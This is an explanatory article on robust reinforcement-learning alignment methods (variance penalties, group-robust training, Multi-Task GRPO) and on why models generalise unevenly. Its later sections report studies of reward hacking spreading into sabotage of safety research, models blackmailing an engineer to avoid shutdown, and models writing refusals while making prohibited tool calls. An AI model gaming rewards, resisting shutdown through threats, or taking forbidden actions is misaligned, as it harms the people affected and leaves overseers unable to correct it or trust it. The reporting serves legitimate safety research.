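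Inferring groups from a first model works only if that model relies on the shortcut. In a digit-recognition task, Creager and colleagues varied how well colour predicted the answer compared with shape. When the first model learned the shapes through ordinary training, the inferred groups were unhelpful and the final model generalised poorly.

### Zheng and colleagues' algorithm

A reward model can create shortcuts too. In slides about their work, Zheng and colleagues show a policy that answers every harmful prompt with a claim not to understand and a request to rephrase. This reply earns a high reward whatever the question is. One of the prompts only asks about eating a peanut butter sandwich at work when a colleague has a peanut allergy.

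Their algorithm adds a small classifier to ordinary PPO. Attached to the last layer of the critic, it gives each response a probability of belonging to each of two groups. The researchers train this classifier to make the variance between the groups' average returns as large as possible. A return is the total reward from a given point in the response onwards. The policy then maximises

average return − β × variance of the group returns

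With two groups, the variance is a quarter of the squared gap between their averages. If the averages are 4 and 2, the variance is 1, and with β at 0.01 the policy's objective is 3 − 0.01 × 1 = 2.99.

The classifier is repeatedly updated to widen the gap, and the policy to close it. Creager and colleagues had tried this kind of alternating training and found no benefit. They also noted a conceptual difficulty, since the final model should be invariant across every grouping found during training, not just the last one. Zheng and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning leaves little choice but to alternate, because the responses change as the policy does and the group labels must be updated to match.

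The second part of the method is an adaptive KL penalty:

total reward = r(x, y) − η · p · KL(policy ‖ reference model)

Here p is the probability that the response belongs to the group with the higher return. With η at 0.05 and a KL divergence of 20, the penalty on a response is 0.9 points if p is 0.9 but only 0.2 if p is 0.2. The smaller penalty lets the policy move further from the reference model on material where it scores poorly. The larger penalty is meant to stop it from exploiting the reward model on material where it already scores well.

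### Results with human and GPT-4 judges

The researchers used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. For dialogue, they trained the reward model on Anthropic's 161,000 comparisons of helpful and harmless responses. For summarisation, they trained it on human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They compared their method with SFT, PPO with and without a KL penalty, and direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains the policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. It does this by using the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty to express the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities.

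The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the group method's response and how often it preferred the opponent's. The rest were ties.

| Opponent | Harmful prompts | Helpful prompts | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.9% to 19.8% | 39.6% to 7.7% | 77.8% to 9.8% |
| PPO, no KL penalty | 58.2% to 16.5% | 40.1% to 4.8% | 46.3% to 32.2% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 40.4% to 25.9% | 29.5% to 6.7% | 34.1% to 17.7% |
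| DPO | 29.6% to 29.5% | 33.2% to 13.9% | 30.4% to 21.5% |

The method beat PPO with a KL penalty on all three tasks, though nearly two-thirds of the comparisons on helpful prompts were ties. DPO, which is simpler and uses no groups, did as well as the group method on harmful prompts. GPT-4 was instructed to assess potential harm even when comparing summaries, where harm is an odd criterion. But human judges, who also considered usefulness and quality, gave similar results. They preferred the group method's summaries to those of PPO with a KL penalty by 37.1% to 20.2%.

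The paper's significance test is less convincing. It checks whether wins, ties and losses differ from an even three-way split, so a result of 10% wins, 80% ties and 10% losses could count as highly significant. Its p-value of 0.014 for the comparison with DPO therefore doesn't show that the group method is better. A suitable test would compare wins with losses.

To test the group method out of distribution, Zheng and colleagues took harmful prompts from another dataset and replaced the Reddit posts with news articles. On news, the method lost to PPO without a KL penalty 12.8% of the time, down from 32.2% on Reddit. This could mean that the method summarises news well or that plain PPO summarises it badly. Against SFT and DPO, the method won slightly less often on news than on Reddit. The evidence that it generalises better than PPO is therefore stronger than the evidence that it generalises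 better than DPO.

The paper's sample responses are mixed too. The group method's policy refused to give the easiest way to break into an empty house, while the policies trained with DPO and KL-penalised PPO suggested methods. But when asked about the best time to rob a Girl Scout cookie stall, the group method's policy suggested that a quiet location or a late hour might make the robbery easier, before advising against it.

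### Which part of the method helps?

Zheng and colleagues removed each part in turn and compared the results with PPO with a KL penalty:

| Version | Harmful prompts | Helpful prompts | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 40.4% to 25.9% | 29.5% to 6.7% | 34.1% to 17.7% |
| Variance penalty only | 35.2% to 28.5% | 24.6% to 9.2% | 31.3% to 22.9% |
| Adaptive KL penalty only | 31.1% to 30.1% | 23.4% to 19.5% | 29.3% to 24.4% |

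The variance penalty contributed more than the adaptive KL penalty, and the two together did better than the sum of their separate gains. Because p is never more than 1, the adaptive KL penalty is never stronger than the fixed one at the same η, so some of its benefit may come from a weaker penalty overall. A comparison with a lower fixed penalty would settle this. In the training curves, the adaptive version reached a higher reward at the same KL divergence, which suggests that a weaker penalty doesn't explain all of the benefit. But the policy was trained to maximise that reward, so it isn't an independent measure of quality.

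The curves also show the return rising and then falling under PPO, but rising and levelling off under the group method. The paper uses "PPO" to mean the version without a KL penalty, which the researchers say is unstable on the dialogue data. Both versions of their own method have some KL penalty, so the curves can't show that the groups make training more stable than an ordinary KL penalty does.

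### The risk of levelling down

A policy can close the gap between two groups by doing worse on the group with the higher return. When β is 1, the objective is the average return minus the variance. If the groups' returns are 4 and 2, the average is 3 and the variance is 1, so the objective is 2.00. If the returns are 2.5 and 2, the average is 2.25 and the variance is 0.0625, so the objective is 2.19. The second policy scores higher, although it is worse on one group and no better on the other.

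With two groups of equal size, raising the better group's return lowers the objective whenever the gap is more than 1/β. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the gap exceeds this threshold and the two groups' gradients don't lie along the same line, some change to the model's weights improves the objective while making the better group worse.

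Zheng and colleagues set β to 0.01, which puts the threshold at a gap of 100. They clip individual reward scores at 5, so two scores can't differ by that much. But their formula for a group's return adds a term for every token, and responses can be up to 512 tokens long, so the threshold may be easier to reach than the clipping suggests.

Their tests with other values of β are more informative. With β at 1, the method had a lower win rate than PPO with a KL penalty on harmful prompts (27.4% against 36.9%) and on summaries (23.7% against 33.3%), though it still won on helpful prompts. Levelling down would produce this pattern, but win rates alone can't show that the better group's returns fell. At 0.05 and 0.1, the method kept its lead in dialogue but was only about level on summaries, so it had a clear advantage on summaries at just one of the four values tested. At that value, levelling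 down doesn't seem to have been the main effect, because the average return kept rising while the gap narrowed.

Some levelling down may also be justified. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* argues that good generalisation can require higher risk in the domains where a model does best. A model that switches from background to shape drops from 90% to 82% in the second country, but it can then recognise cows on beaches. The same paper warns that the variance penalty can't distinguish a model that has learned too little from data that is inherently noisy, and can force "equally bad predictions everywhere". Levelling down is therefore useful when the policy does better on one group because of a shortcut, but if that group is simply easier, it lowers quality without any benefit.

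### A later test of the variance penalty

Wang and colleagues tested a variance penalty in reinforcement learning with a 14-billion-parameter model. They wrote each problem in several forms. Some forms had checkable answers, such as multiple choice, and a language model judged most of the open-ended ones. The researchers counted a problem as solved only if the model got every form right, which is close to the consistency users expect of an assistant. The table shows the share of problems solved, with out-of-distribution results in brackets.

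| Training | Safety | Moral reasoning | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.2% (13.7%) | 34.3% (14.7%) | 64.6% (40.7%) |
| GRPO with variance penalty | 35.4% (8.8%) | 7.2% (3.7%) | 60.7% (42.5%) |
| GRPO with one-sided penalty | 84.6% (60.8%) | 59.9% (47.8%) | 63.7% (61.1%) |

The variance penalty did serious damage in safety and moral reasoning but little in mathematics. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the rewards, because most mathematics problems could be checked automatically in every form. In the other two domains, the policy could close the gap between forms by getting worse at the reliable, checkable ones.

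The size of the in-distribution drop is uncertain. The variance penalty's two in-distribution safety scores don't correspond to a whole number of problems out of 104, although all the others in the paper's results do. They may be averages over several runs, or errors. The penalty also made safety and moral reasoning worse out of distribution, where the scores do correspond to whole numbers of problems.

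The one-sided penalty treats the policy's score on the checkable forms as a fixed target:

(risk on open-ended form − risk on checkable form)²

Training ignores the penalty's effect on the checkable form, so the penalty gives the policy no direct reason to get worse there. It also discourages open-ended answers that score suspiciously higher than the checkable ones. In one test, the researchers replaced the judge with a rule that rewarded any response containing an apology such as "I am sorry". The policy trained with ordinary GRPO learned to exploit the rule without becoming safer, while the policy trained with the one-sided penalty did become safer.

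This is the closest to an independent test of Zheng and colleagues' idea, but it is not a replication. The groups were known in advance, the rewards did not come from human preferences, and a smaller variance penalty might have done less harm. The one-sided version also requires a checkable form of each task, which is easy to write for a sum but not for a tactful payment reminder.

### What the inferred groups represent

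Creager and colleagues' groups separate examples where a shortcut works from those where it fails. Zheng and colleagues' classifier is based only on differences in return, and it would find groups even if the returns differed by chance. Their paper shows one group learning quickly and the other slowly, but the method itself produces part of the gap between the curves.

The formula also doesn't keep the groups balanced. Suppose six responses have returns of 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 9. Splitting them into a lower and an upper half gives a gap of 3.3, but putting the 9 in a group of its own gives a gap of 6.8. The classifier can't sort responses this freely, because it has to work from features the critic has already computed. It may therefore group them by something more general, such as the type of request, but the objective doesn't require this.

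The classifier also sorts responses, not prompts. If the policy writes a good and a poor payment reminder for the same customer, the classifier can put them in different groups. Equal returns across such groups would not mean that the assistant is equally good at summaries and code.

Using more groups might match real domains more closely. On harmful prompts, the method won 40.4% of comparisons against PPO with a KL penalty and lost 25.9% when it used two groups. With ten groups, it won 47.6% and lost 16.2%, but its losses on summaries rose from 17.7% to 26.1%. The researchers also trained separate policies for dialogue and summaries, so they didn't test whether a single model could perform more evenly across both.

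Even well-chosen groups may not expose a shortcut. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classification, stresses that invariant risk minimisation depends on shortcuts varying in strength between environments. If the reward model overrates long answers equally in both groups, a policy can pad all its answers without widening the gap between them. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) constructs a simple case in which the method chooses an invariant predictor that generalises worse than an alternative. Creager and colleagues cite a careful comparison on image tasks in which no invariant method consistently beat ordinary training.

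### Equal scores and unequal quality

Rewards for different prompts have no common zero point. This doesn't affect which policy has the highest average reward, but it can change which has the lowest variance.

Suppose code and summaries form the two groups. One reward model scores good code 6.2, poor code 5.2 and a good summary 1.1. Another scores the code 1.2 and 0.2 and the summary 1.1. Both models predict the same human choices. With β at 1, the objective for a policy that writes good summaries is:

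| Reward model | With good code | With poor code |
|---|---|---|
| First | −2.85 | −1.05 |
| Second | 1.15 | 0.45 |

Under the first reward model, the policy scores higher by writing poor code. Zheng and colleagues normalise their reward scores, but normalising every prompt's scores in the same way would not remove these differences. People and GPT-4 also judged the final responses, which is the best evidence that the method's gains are not just an artefact of the reward scale. Those judgements show that the responses improved on average, but they don't show whether quality became more even.

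An alternative is to make the reward model more consistent across domains. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) trains a reward model on human preferences from one domain and unlabelled text from another. In one test, the model had to pick the odd one out from five foods. If four were fruits in every training example, it could succeed by choosing whatever was not a fruit. A reward model trained in the ordinary way apparently learned this shortcut and often did no better than chance on other foods, whereas the domain-invariant version learned the real task. The method needs no preference labels from the new domain, but it does need text from that domain, so the developer has to know which domain to prepare for.

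### Is it safe to relax the KL penalty on hard prompts?

Some prompts get low rewards because the policy has not yet found a good answer, and it makes sense to let the policy move further from the starting model on these. Others may get low rewards because the reward model is unreliable on them, for example because labellers compared few similar responses. More freedom on those prompts makes it easier for the policy to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Aouad and colleagues' theory is consistent with this, since it implies that the policy should stay closer to the starting model in domains with fewer relevant comparisons.

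Zheng and colleagues' ablations show no sign of this problem. Adding the adaptive penalty to the variance penalty improved results on all three tasks, as judged by both GPT-4 and the reward model. But they trained for only one pass through the prompts, and reward hacking tends to get worse as a policy moves further from its starting point.

Later work adapts the KL penalty in other ways. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) weights the penalty at each token by how certain the original model was, so the policy can change most where that model was unsure. This beat the standard penalty in experiments on adding long numbers. Because the weight doesn't depend on the reward, a mistaken score can't loosen the penalty, though an overconfident original model can still restrict the policy. *APO* (2025), which studies models that reason about images, sets the penalty by each problem's difficulty, estimated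 from a group of sampled responses. In its experiments, a model without the penalty learned faster at first, but its reasoning performance later declined, and it did consistently worse on general benchmarks than a model with the penalty. Relaxing the penalty to help with hard prompts can therefore make an assistant worse at other tasks.

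## Do methods that train for the worst-performing group work better?

A variance penalty can reward a policy for getting worse on the groups where it does well. Training to raise the lowest group score removes this incentive, but it doesn't penalise the policy for letting higher scores fall towards the lowest.

Training for the lowest score is a form of distributionally robust optimisation, which looks for the model that does best on the least favourable mix of data. In the group version, the developer lists the groups and chooses the policy that maximises

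min over g of J_g(policy)

where J_g is the policy's average score on group g. The lowest score is also a floor for every mixture of the groups. If a policy scores 78% on code, 62% on summaries and 68% on invoice jobs, no mix of those tasks can bring its average below 62%.

### Three rounds of reweighting

Training alternates between updating the group weights and updating the policy on the weighted groups. A common rule multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × error), where η sets how fast the weights change, and then rescales the weights so they add up to 1.

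Suppose η is 2 and the three tasks start with equal weights. If the error rates are 20% on code, 40% on summaries and 70% on invoices, the multipliers are 1.49, 2.23 and 4.06. Invoices then get 52% of the weight. The table continues the example with made-up results for the policy updates.

| Round | Success on code, summaries, invoices | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80%, 60%, 30% | 19%, 29%, 52% |
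| 2 | 80%, 62%, 50% | 12%, 26%, 61% |
| 3 | 78%, 62%, 68% | 10%, 29%, 61% |

The lowest score has risen from 30% to 62%, while the score for code has fallen by two points. Summaries are now the weakest task, but invoices still have twice the weight of summaries because each weight reflects the errors from every round so far. At the latest error rates, the two weights would take six more rounds to become equal.

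### A warning from image recognition

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced this algorithm for large neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Others had already proposed the objective, but the paper added a stable way to optimise it. It also warned that a large network can fit every training example, including those in the smallest group. The training error is then zero in every group, so the algorithm has no weak group to favour, yet the model may still fail on new examples.

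In one test, models had to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men, so a model could do well by associating blond hair with women. The table compares how models trained with ordinary and worst-group methods performed on new photographs.

| Setting | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst group | Robust, average | Robust, worst group |
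|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 94.8% | 41.1% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.8% | 37.8% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 94.6% | 25.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |

Worst-group training made no difference until the researchers also regularised the model, which kept it from fitting the training data perfectly. Regularisation alone lowered the worst group's accuracy. The two work together because a regularised model has to make some errors on the training data, and the group weights influence where it makes them.

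Giving every group equal weight does not reliably match the robust method. It worked nearly as well on the photographs, but did worse on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. On that test, the worst group scored 64.8% with equal weights, 66.4% with ordinary training and 77.7% with the robust method.

### Adapting the method to GRPO

*Multi-Task GRPO*, which Ramesh and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, applies worst-group training to reinforcement learning with automatic checks. The usual worst-group algorithm raises the weight of the group with the highest loss, but GRPO's loss is a poor guide to performance. It is zero whenever all of a prompt's rollouts get the same reward, so a task the model always fails can have the same loss as one it always solves. The researchers instead set the weights using each task's average reward.

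Strict worst-task training was also unstable. If three tasks have rewards of 0.40, 0.41 and 0.60, the objective puts all the weight on the one at 0.40, then moves it all as soon as another task becomes the worst. In one run, the weight of the worst task rose quickly towards 1 and stayed there until a different task fell behind. The model hardly trained on Countdown, the arithmetic game, after the early steps.

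Multi-Task GRPO therefore considers how fast each task is improving as well. The signal for task k is

I_k + λJ_k

where J_k is its average reward and I_k is how much the latest policy update improved its GRPO objective. Tasks with a signal below the weighted average gain weight. Suppose λ is 0.2 and two tasks both have a reward of 0.30, but one has just improved by 0.05 and the other has stalled. Their signals are 0.11 and 0.06, so the stalled task gets more weight. A larger λ puts more emphasis on the lowest reward, and a smaller one on even progress.

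The task weights have little effect if most of a task's prompts give no training signal. The method's sampler discards those prompts and draws replacements from the same task until each task has its intended share of the batch or the sampler reaches a limit on attempts. It also draws more prompts from tasks where it expects to discard more. If 80% of one task's prompts and 20% of another's usually give no signal, the sampler needs about 250 prompts from the first task and 63 from the second to fill 50 places for each.

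### Worst-task and average accuracy

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on Countdown, logic puzzles and the rule-finding task ARC. The full method scored 58.8% on its worst task, 28 points above ordinary GRPO and 6 above DAPO, a variant that replaces prompts that give no training signal but doesn't control each task's share of the prompts.

The method takes about 10% longer per step than DAPO, so comparing them at equal training time is fairer. The table shows accuracy after 80 hours, with a slightly smaller λ.

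| Method | Worst task | Average |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.5% | 53.7% |
| DAPO | 43.2% | 59.4% |
| Multi-Task GRPO | 53.6% | 60.6% |

The full method took 38.6 hours to reach 50% worst-task accuracy, while DAPO took 98 hours. The gain did not lower average accuracy.

However, most of the improvement over GRPO came from the sampler, not from worst-group weighting. In runs of the usual length, equal task weights with the sampler gave 54.6% accuracy on the worst task and 68.9% on average, compared with 30.3% and 52.0% for ordinary GRPO. Changing the weights without the sampler raised worst-task accuracy only to 41.9% and cut the average to 43.9%. In that run, ARC was meant to get about 80% of the weight but supplied only about 45% of the prompts that gave a training signal. Adding adaptive weights to the sampler raised worst-task accuracy by another 4 points.

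The researchers then split each of the three tasks into easy, medium and hard versions, making nine tasks. With λ at 1.2, the worst task reached 46.3%, 16 points above GRPO and 6 above DAPO. Raising λ consistently improved the worst task and lowered the average. Training on one puzzle type after another reached at most 41.1% on the worst task and caused some forgetting of earlier types.

This experiment also gives the better evidence that measuring improvement helps. A simpler remedy for unstable weights is to pull them back towards equality. With three tasks, a strong pull matched the full method's accuracy on the worst task and had a higher average accuracy. With nine tasks, the same pull did worse than DAPO on the weakest task.

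The results extend to a larger model and more varied tasks. Qwen2.5-7B, trained on mathematics, ARC, chemistry and physics, reached a worst-task accuracy of 15.0% with GRPO, 25.0% with DAPO and 37.6% with the paper's method at a λ of 0.2. Lowering λ to 0.05 favoured average accuracy over worst-task accuracy, which fell to 33.1%. The best λ differed between experiments, so a developer would have to tune it for each new mixture of tasks.

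### Grouping prompts by difficulty

Developers can also define groups without naming any tasks. Panaganti and colleagues at Tencent sort prompts into ten groups by the model's current pass@8, the probability that at least one of eight attempts is correct. A model that solves a problem on 20% of attempts has a pass@8 of 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. Prompts change groups as the model learns, but only when their scores are clearly past a boundary, so that random variation doesn't move them back and forth.

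The researchers tested two uses of these groups. Prompt-GDRO gives more weight to updates from groups with a high loss. Rollout-GDRO does not change this weighting, but shifts rollouts to groups where the training signal is noisy while keeping an average of four per prompt.

Their analysis shows that the best number of rollouts for a group is proportional to the square root of its variance. Suppose two groups of equal size have variances of 1 and 9, and the budget allows an average of four rollouts per prompt. The square roots are 1 and 3, so the groups should get two and six rollouts per prompt. The average noise is then (1/2 + 9/6)/2 = 1.0, which is 20% less than the (1/4 + 9/4)/2 = 1.25 when both groups get four.

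The table shows pass@8 on the test problems for three sizes of Qwen3 model.

| Model | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| 4 billion | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| 8 billion | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

These are gains of 5 to 7 percentage points. The paper's largest figure, 13.13%, is the relative gain for the 4-billion-parameter model under Prompt-GDRO. Pass@8 gives full credit for one success in eight attempts, so it is a poor measure of whether a user will get the right answer on a single try. But single-attempt accuracy also rose. Averaged over the paper's six test columns, the 4-billion-parameter model went from 38.0% to 43.6% with Prompt-GDRO and 43.5% with Rollout-GDRO. The researchers used the best checkpoint from each run, so all these scores may be somewhat optimistic.

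The training data were all mathematics problems, grouped by difficulty. Scores on science questions also rose, but because the groups all came from one domain, the experiments can't show whether the method would keep a model's summarisation from falling behind its coding.

Prompt-GDRO also may not train for the worst group at all. Late in training, most of its weight went to groups with a pass@8 between 60% and 90%. If attempts are independent, the model solves those problems on about 11% to 25% of single attempts, so they are not the ones it always fails. This is probably because the method measures difficulty with GRPO's own loss, which stays near zero when every attempt fails. The method is therefore more like a curriculum of difficult but learnable problems, which may be why it works. In a small separate study, the researchers did measure the worst group's single-attempt accuracy on a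 mathematics benchmark, and it rose from 33.9% to 39.6%.

### Groups of people

The worst-performing group is hard to identify with a learned reward, because scores for different prompts have no common zero point. Training for the worst group may therefore concentrate on a domain that scores low without performing worse.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers as *Multi-Task GRPO*, avoids this by comparing losses on human preferences instead of rewards. Its groups are sets of people with different preferences, such as nationalities or teams in a company. The method applies DPO to each group's comparisons and gives more weight to groups with a higher cumulative loss. The DPO loss compares two responses to the same prompt, so the missing zero point doesn't matter.

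The method also adds a description of the group to the prompt. Suppose 80% of labellers want short summaries and 20% want detailed ones. A policy that maximises average satisfaction always writes short summaries and never satisfies the minority. Without group information, a policy that maximises the worst-off group's satisfaction writes each kind half the time, and average satisfaction falls from 80% to 50%. If the prompt identifies the group, one policy can satisfy everyone, but the assistant then has to know which group a user belongs to.

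Ramesh and colleagues tested their method on opinion data from different groups around the world. They found that it substantially improved results for the worst-performing groups and reduced the differences in loss between groups. They warned that optimising only for the worst group might be too conservative and lower average performance, and they also explored a compromise between worst-group and average performance.

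*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026; first released in September 2025) presents another approach, which needs no list of groups. It protects the policy against every data distribution within a chosen distance of the training distribution. At each step, the policy writes two responses to a prompt, and training makes the change in their relative log-probability match the difference in their rewards. One version of the method then gives more weight to pairs with a large error. If two pairs have errors of 1 and 3 and the temperature setting is 2, they get 27% and 73% of the weight.

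One study trained a small model on simulated preferences that put 10% of the weight on expressing anger and 90% on fear, and varied this mix in testing. Ordinary DPO and the non-robust version of the study's method got steadily worse as the mix moved away from the one used in training. The robust versions held up better, especially one that measures distance by the chi-squared divergence, which is based on squared changes in probability. In a second experiment, robust training also improved a 1-billion-parameter model's scores on qualities that training had not targeted. The preferences in both experiments came from models, so the results show robustness to a controlled change in the reward, not to real disagreement between people.

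### When the weakest group cannot improve

A group can have the highest loss because its data are noisy. Suppose one group of labellers chooses at random, while another agrees on the better response 90% of the time. Even a perfect model of their choices has an average loss of 0.69 on the first group and 0.33 on the second. With η at 0.1 and equal starting weights, the random group would have about 40 times the weight of the other group after 100 rounds, although the policy can learn nothing from its choices.

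Impossible tasks cause a similar problem. A task with a success rate of zero always ranks as the worst, but it provides no gradient however much weight it gets. Multi-Task GRPO's measure of improvement does not solve this, because it can't distinguish a task that has stalled through neglect from one the model can't learn. Its sampler would also waste rollouts looking for useful prompts. Prompt-GDRO may be less vulnerable, since problems the model always fails do not produce a high GRPO loss. Developers can reduce the risk by capping each group's weight or by removing tasks that show no progress after a trial period.

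Another risk is that the model may memorise the few examples in a small group. Sagawa and colleagues partly corrected for this by adding a term to each group's loss that is larger for smaller groups. In a test with photographs of land birds and water birds, where the smallest group had 56 training examples, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

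The guaranteed minimum score applies only to mixtures of the listed groups. An assistant that scores at least 62% on code, news summaries and invoice jobs could still score 30% on summaries of court rulings. Sagawa and colleagues and Ramesh and colleagues both leave robustness beyond the listed groups to future work. Sahu and Wells protect against every distribution within a chosen distance of the training distribution, which covers some unlisted changes. However, a developer who sets that distance too large may train the policy for combinations of data that would never occur.

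Worst-group training also misses a weakness within a listed domain, such as poor performance in one programming language, unless that weakness has its own group. Splitting the data into smaller groups exposes more of these weaknesses, but each group then has fewer examples, so its score is noisier and the model is more likely to memorise its examples.

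## Why can a model behave well in one setting and badly in another?

Worst-group training can raise a low score only if the developer knows which group to watch. Uneven behaviour is easier to miss than uneven skill, because a model that is able to refuse a dangerous request or admit a mistake may do so only in some settings.

### Alice and Bob

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a model with this fault. They put either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of multiple-choice science questions. They then used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train Google's one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on 1,500 responses from two invented characters, Alice and Bob. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse. Each response opens with the character's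 name to show who is answering. After SFT, the model answered as each character about half the time.

Next, the researchers ran GRPO using only questions with label A. An automatic check rewarded correct answers regardless of the name. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to zero under label B. The questions were identical, so the model still had the knowledge to answer them. Training under label B had the opposite effect.

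The pattern held in several variations:

| Variation | Accuracy where rewarded | Accuracy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters | 46.4% to 91.8% | 44.3% to 0% |
| Reading and science questions, no labels | 17.2% to 34.3% | 36.5% to 0% |
| Characters who reason in English or Chinese, no names | 38% to 87% | 55% to 11% |

### How reward selects a policy

A short proof explains the result. Suppose a model is a mixture of fixed policies, and training can change only the weight w of each one. Each weight depends on a logit, and a higher logit means a larger weight. If policy i earns an average reward rᵢ on the training prompts, and the whole mixture earns R, gradient ascent changes that policy's logit at the rate

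wᵢ × (rᵢ − R)

Suppose Alice earns 0.6 under label A, Bob earns 0, and they start with equal weights. The average is 0.3, so Alice's logit rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. Once Alice has 90% of the weight, her logit is still rising and Bob's is still falling, but at a rate of only 0.054. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the weight of every policy that earns less than the best one shrinks towards zero. The formula doesn't include behaviour under label B, so training can select Alice however badly she behaves there.

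They also prove that when two policies tie for the best reward, the one that starts with more weight keeps extending its lead. A policy called Carol, who answers correctly under both labels, would earn the same reward as Alice under label A. If Alice started with twice Carol's weight, Carol would fall further behind as training continued, even though Carol is the policy the developer would want.

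This result shows that training can succeed by its own measure while the model's behaviour collapses elsewhere, but not how often ordinary models contain policies like these. The researchers wrote the refusals into the SFT data and included no Carol. Training a real model also changes the policies themselves, often for the better. For example, mathematics training improved Yang and colleagues' model at science and logic.

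Another experiment suggests why repeated retraining might not help. The researchers mixed three policies, which answered questions labelled with years up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused later ones. Training on 2025 questions made the 2025 policy dominant, and then training on 2026 questions made the 2026 policy dominant. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout. A developer who kept fixing the latest failures could therefore see steady progress without ever getting a model that could answer the next year's questions.

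### From hacked tests to wider misconduct

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic describe a less artificial case in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). They taught a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating earned the reward. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as sabotaging safety research and cooperating with malicious actors. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases like this, where training on one narrow kind of misconduct leads to many others.

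The group then tried to repair the model with RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that misconduct fell to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some agentic tests, where the model acts through tools. Testing the model only in chat would have missed the remaining misconduct.

MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that three mitigations worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. With inoculation prompting, the model still learns to cheat, but cheating no longer means defying its developer, so it is less likely to lead to wider misbehaviour. Inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude.

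Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced much of this outside Anthropic. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 coding problems with faulty tests. Models that learned to cheat became more willing to blackmail people or frame a colleague in fictional office scenarios. Models trained with the loopholes closed, or with an inoculation prompt, did not. However, Jose and Stastny cite another replication that found no measurable benefit from inoculation.

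Inoculation may also hide misconduct instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with a system prompt that asked for wrong answers. When they reused that prompt with unrelated questions, 11.6% of the answers were misaligned if the model had been trained on its own responses, and 21.6% if it had been trained on another model's. They did not test reinforcement learning, so Anthropic's method may leave less hidden misconduct.

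Training a model to cheat does not always lead to broader misbehaviour. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. The model's cheating rate on a separate set of impossible coding problems rose from 3% to 38%, but its rates of the most serious kinds of emergent misalignment stayed near zero.

### Refusing in words but not in actions

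Released models also behave differently when they have tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, first as ordinary chat and then with suitable tools available. They used simple rules to flag prohibited actions, such as retrieving protected data or acting without the required approval.

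| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Refused requests that led to unsafe actions with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Command R's figure is low partly because it seldom used tools. It called one for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The tool versions of the prompts also named the tools to use, so some of the gap between settings may come from wording. A safety reminder in the system prompt cut Gemma's figure from 25% to 3%, but Qwen's only from 63% to 39%.

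Sometimes a model's words and actions conflict within a single response. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports cases in which a model wrote a refusal and made the prohibited tool call anyway.

Gupta and colleagues looked for a cause and identified a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal. The pattern was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available, and in all five a weaker pattern predicted unsafe tool calls. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented only some of those calls, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all, so the weakened pattern is only part of the explanation.

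### What Anthropic changed in Claude's training

Anthropic had seen a similar failure in Claude 4. In fictional scenarios with tools, the model sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to a gap in the safety training. The vast majority of the data meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary RLHF chat data with no tool use. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues hypothesise that in unfamiliar settings the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about how AI systems behave. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude.

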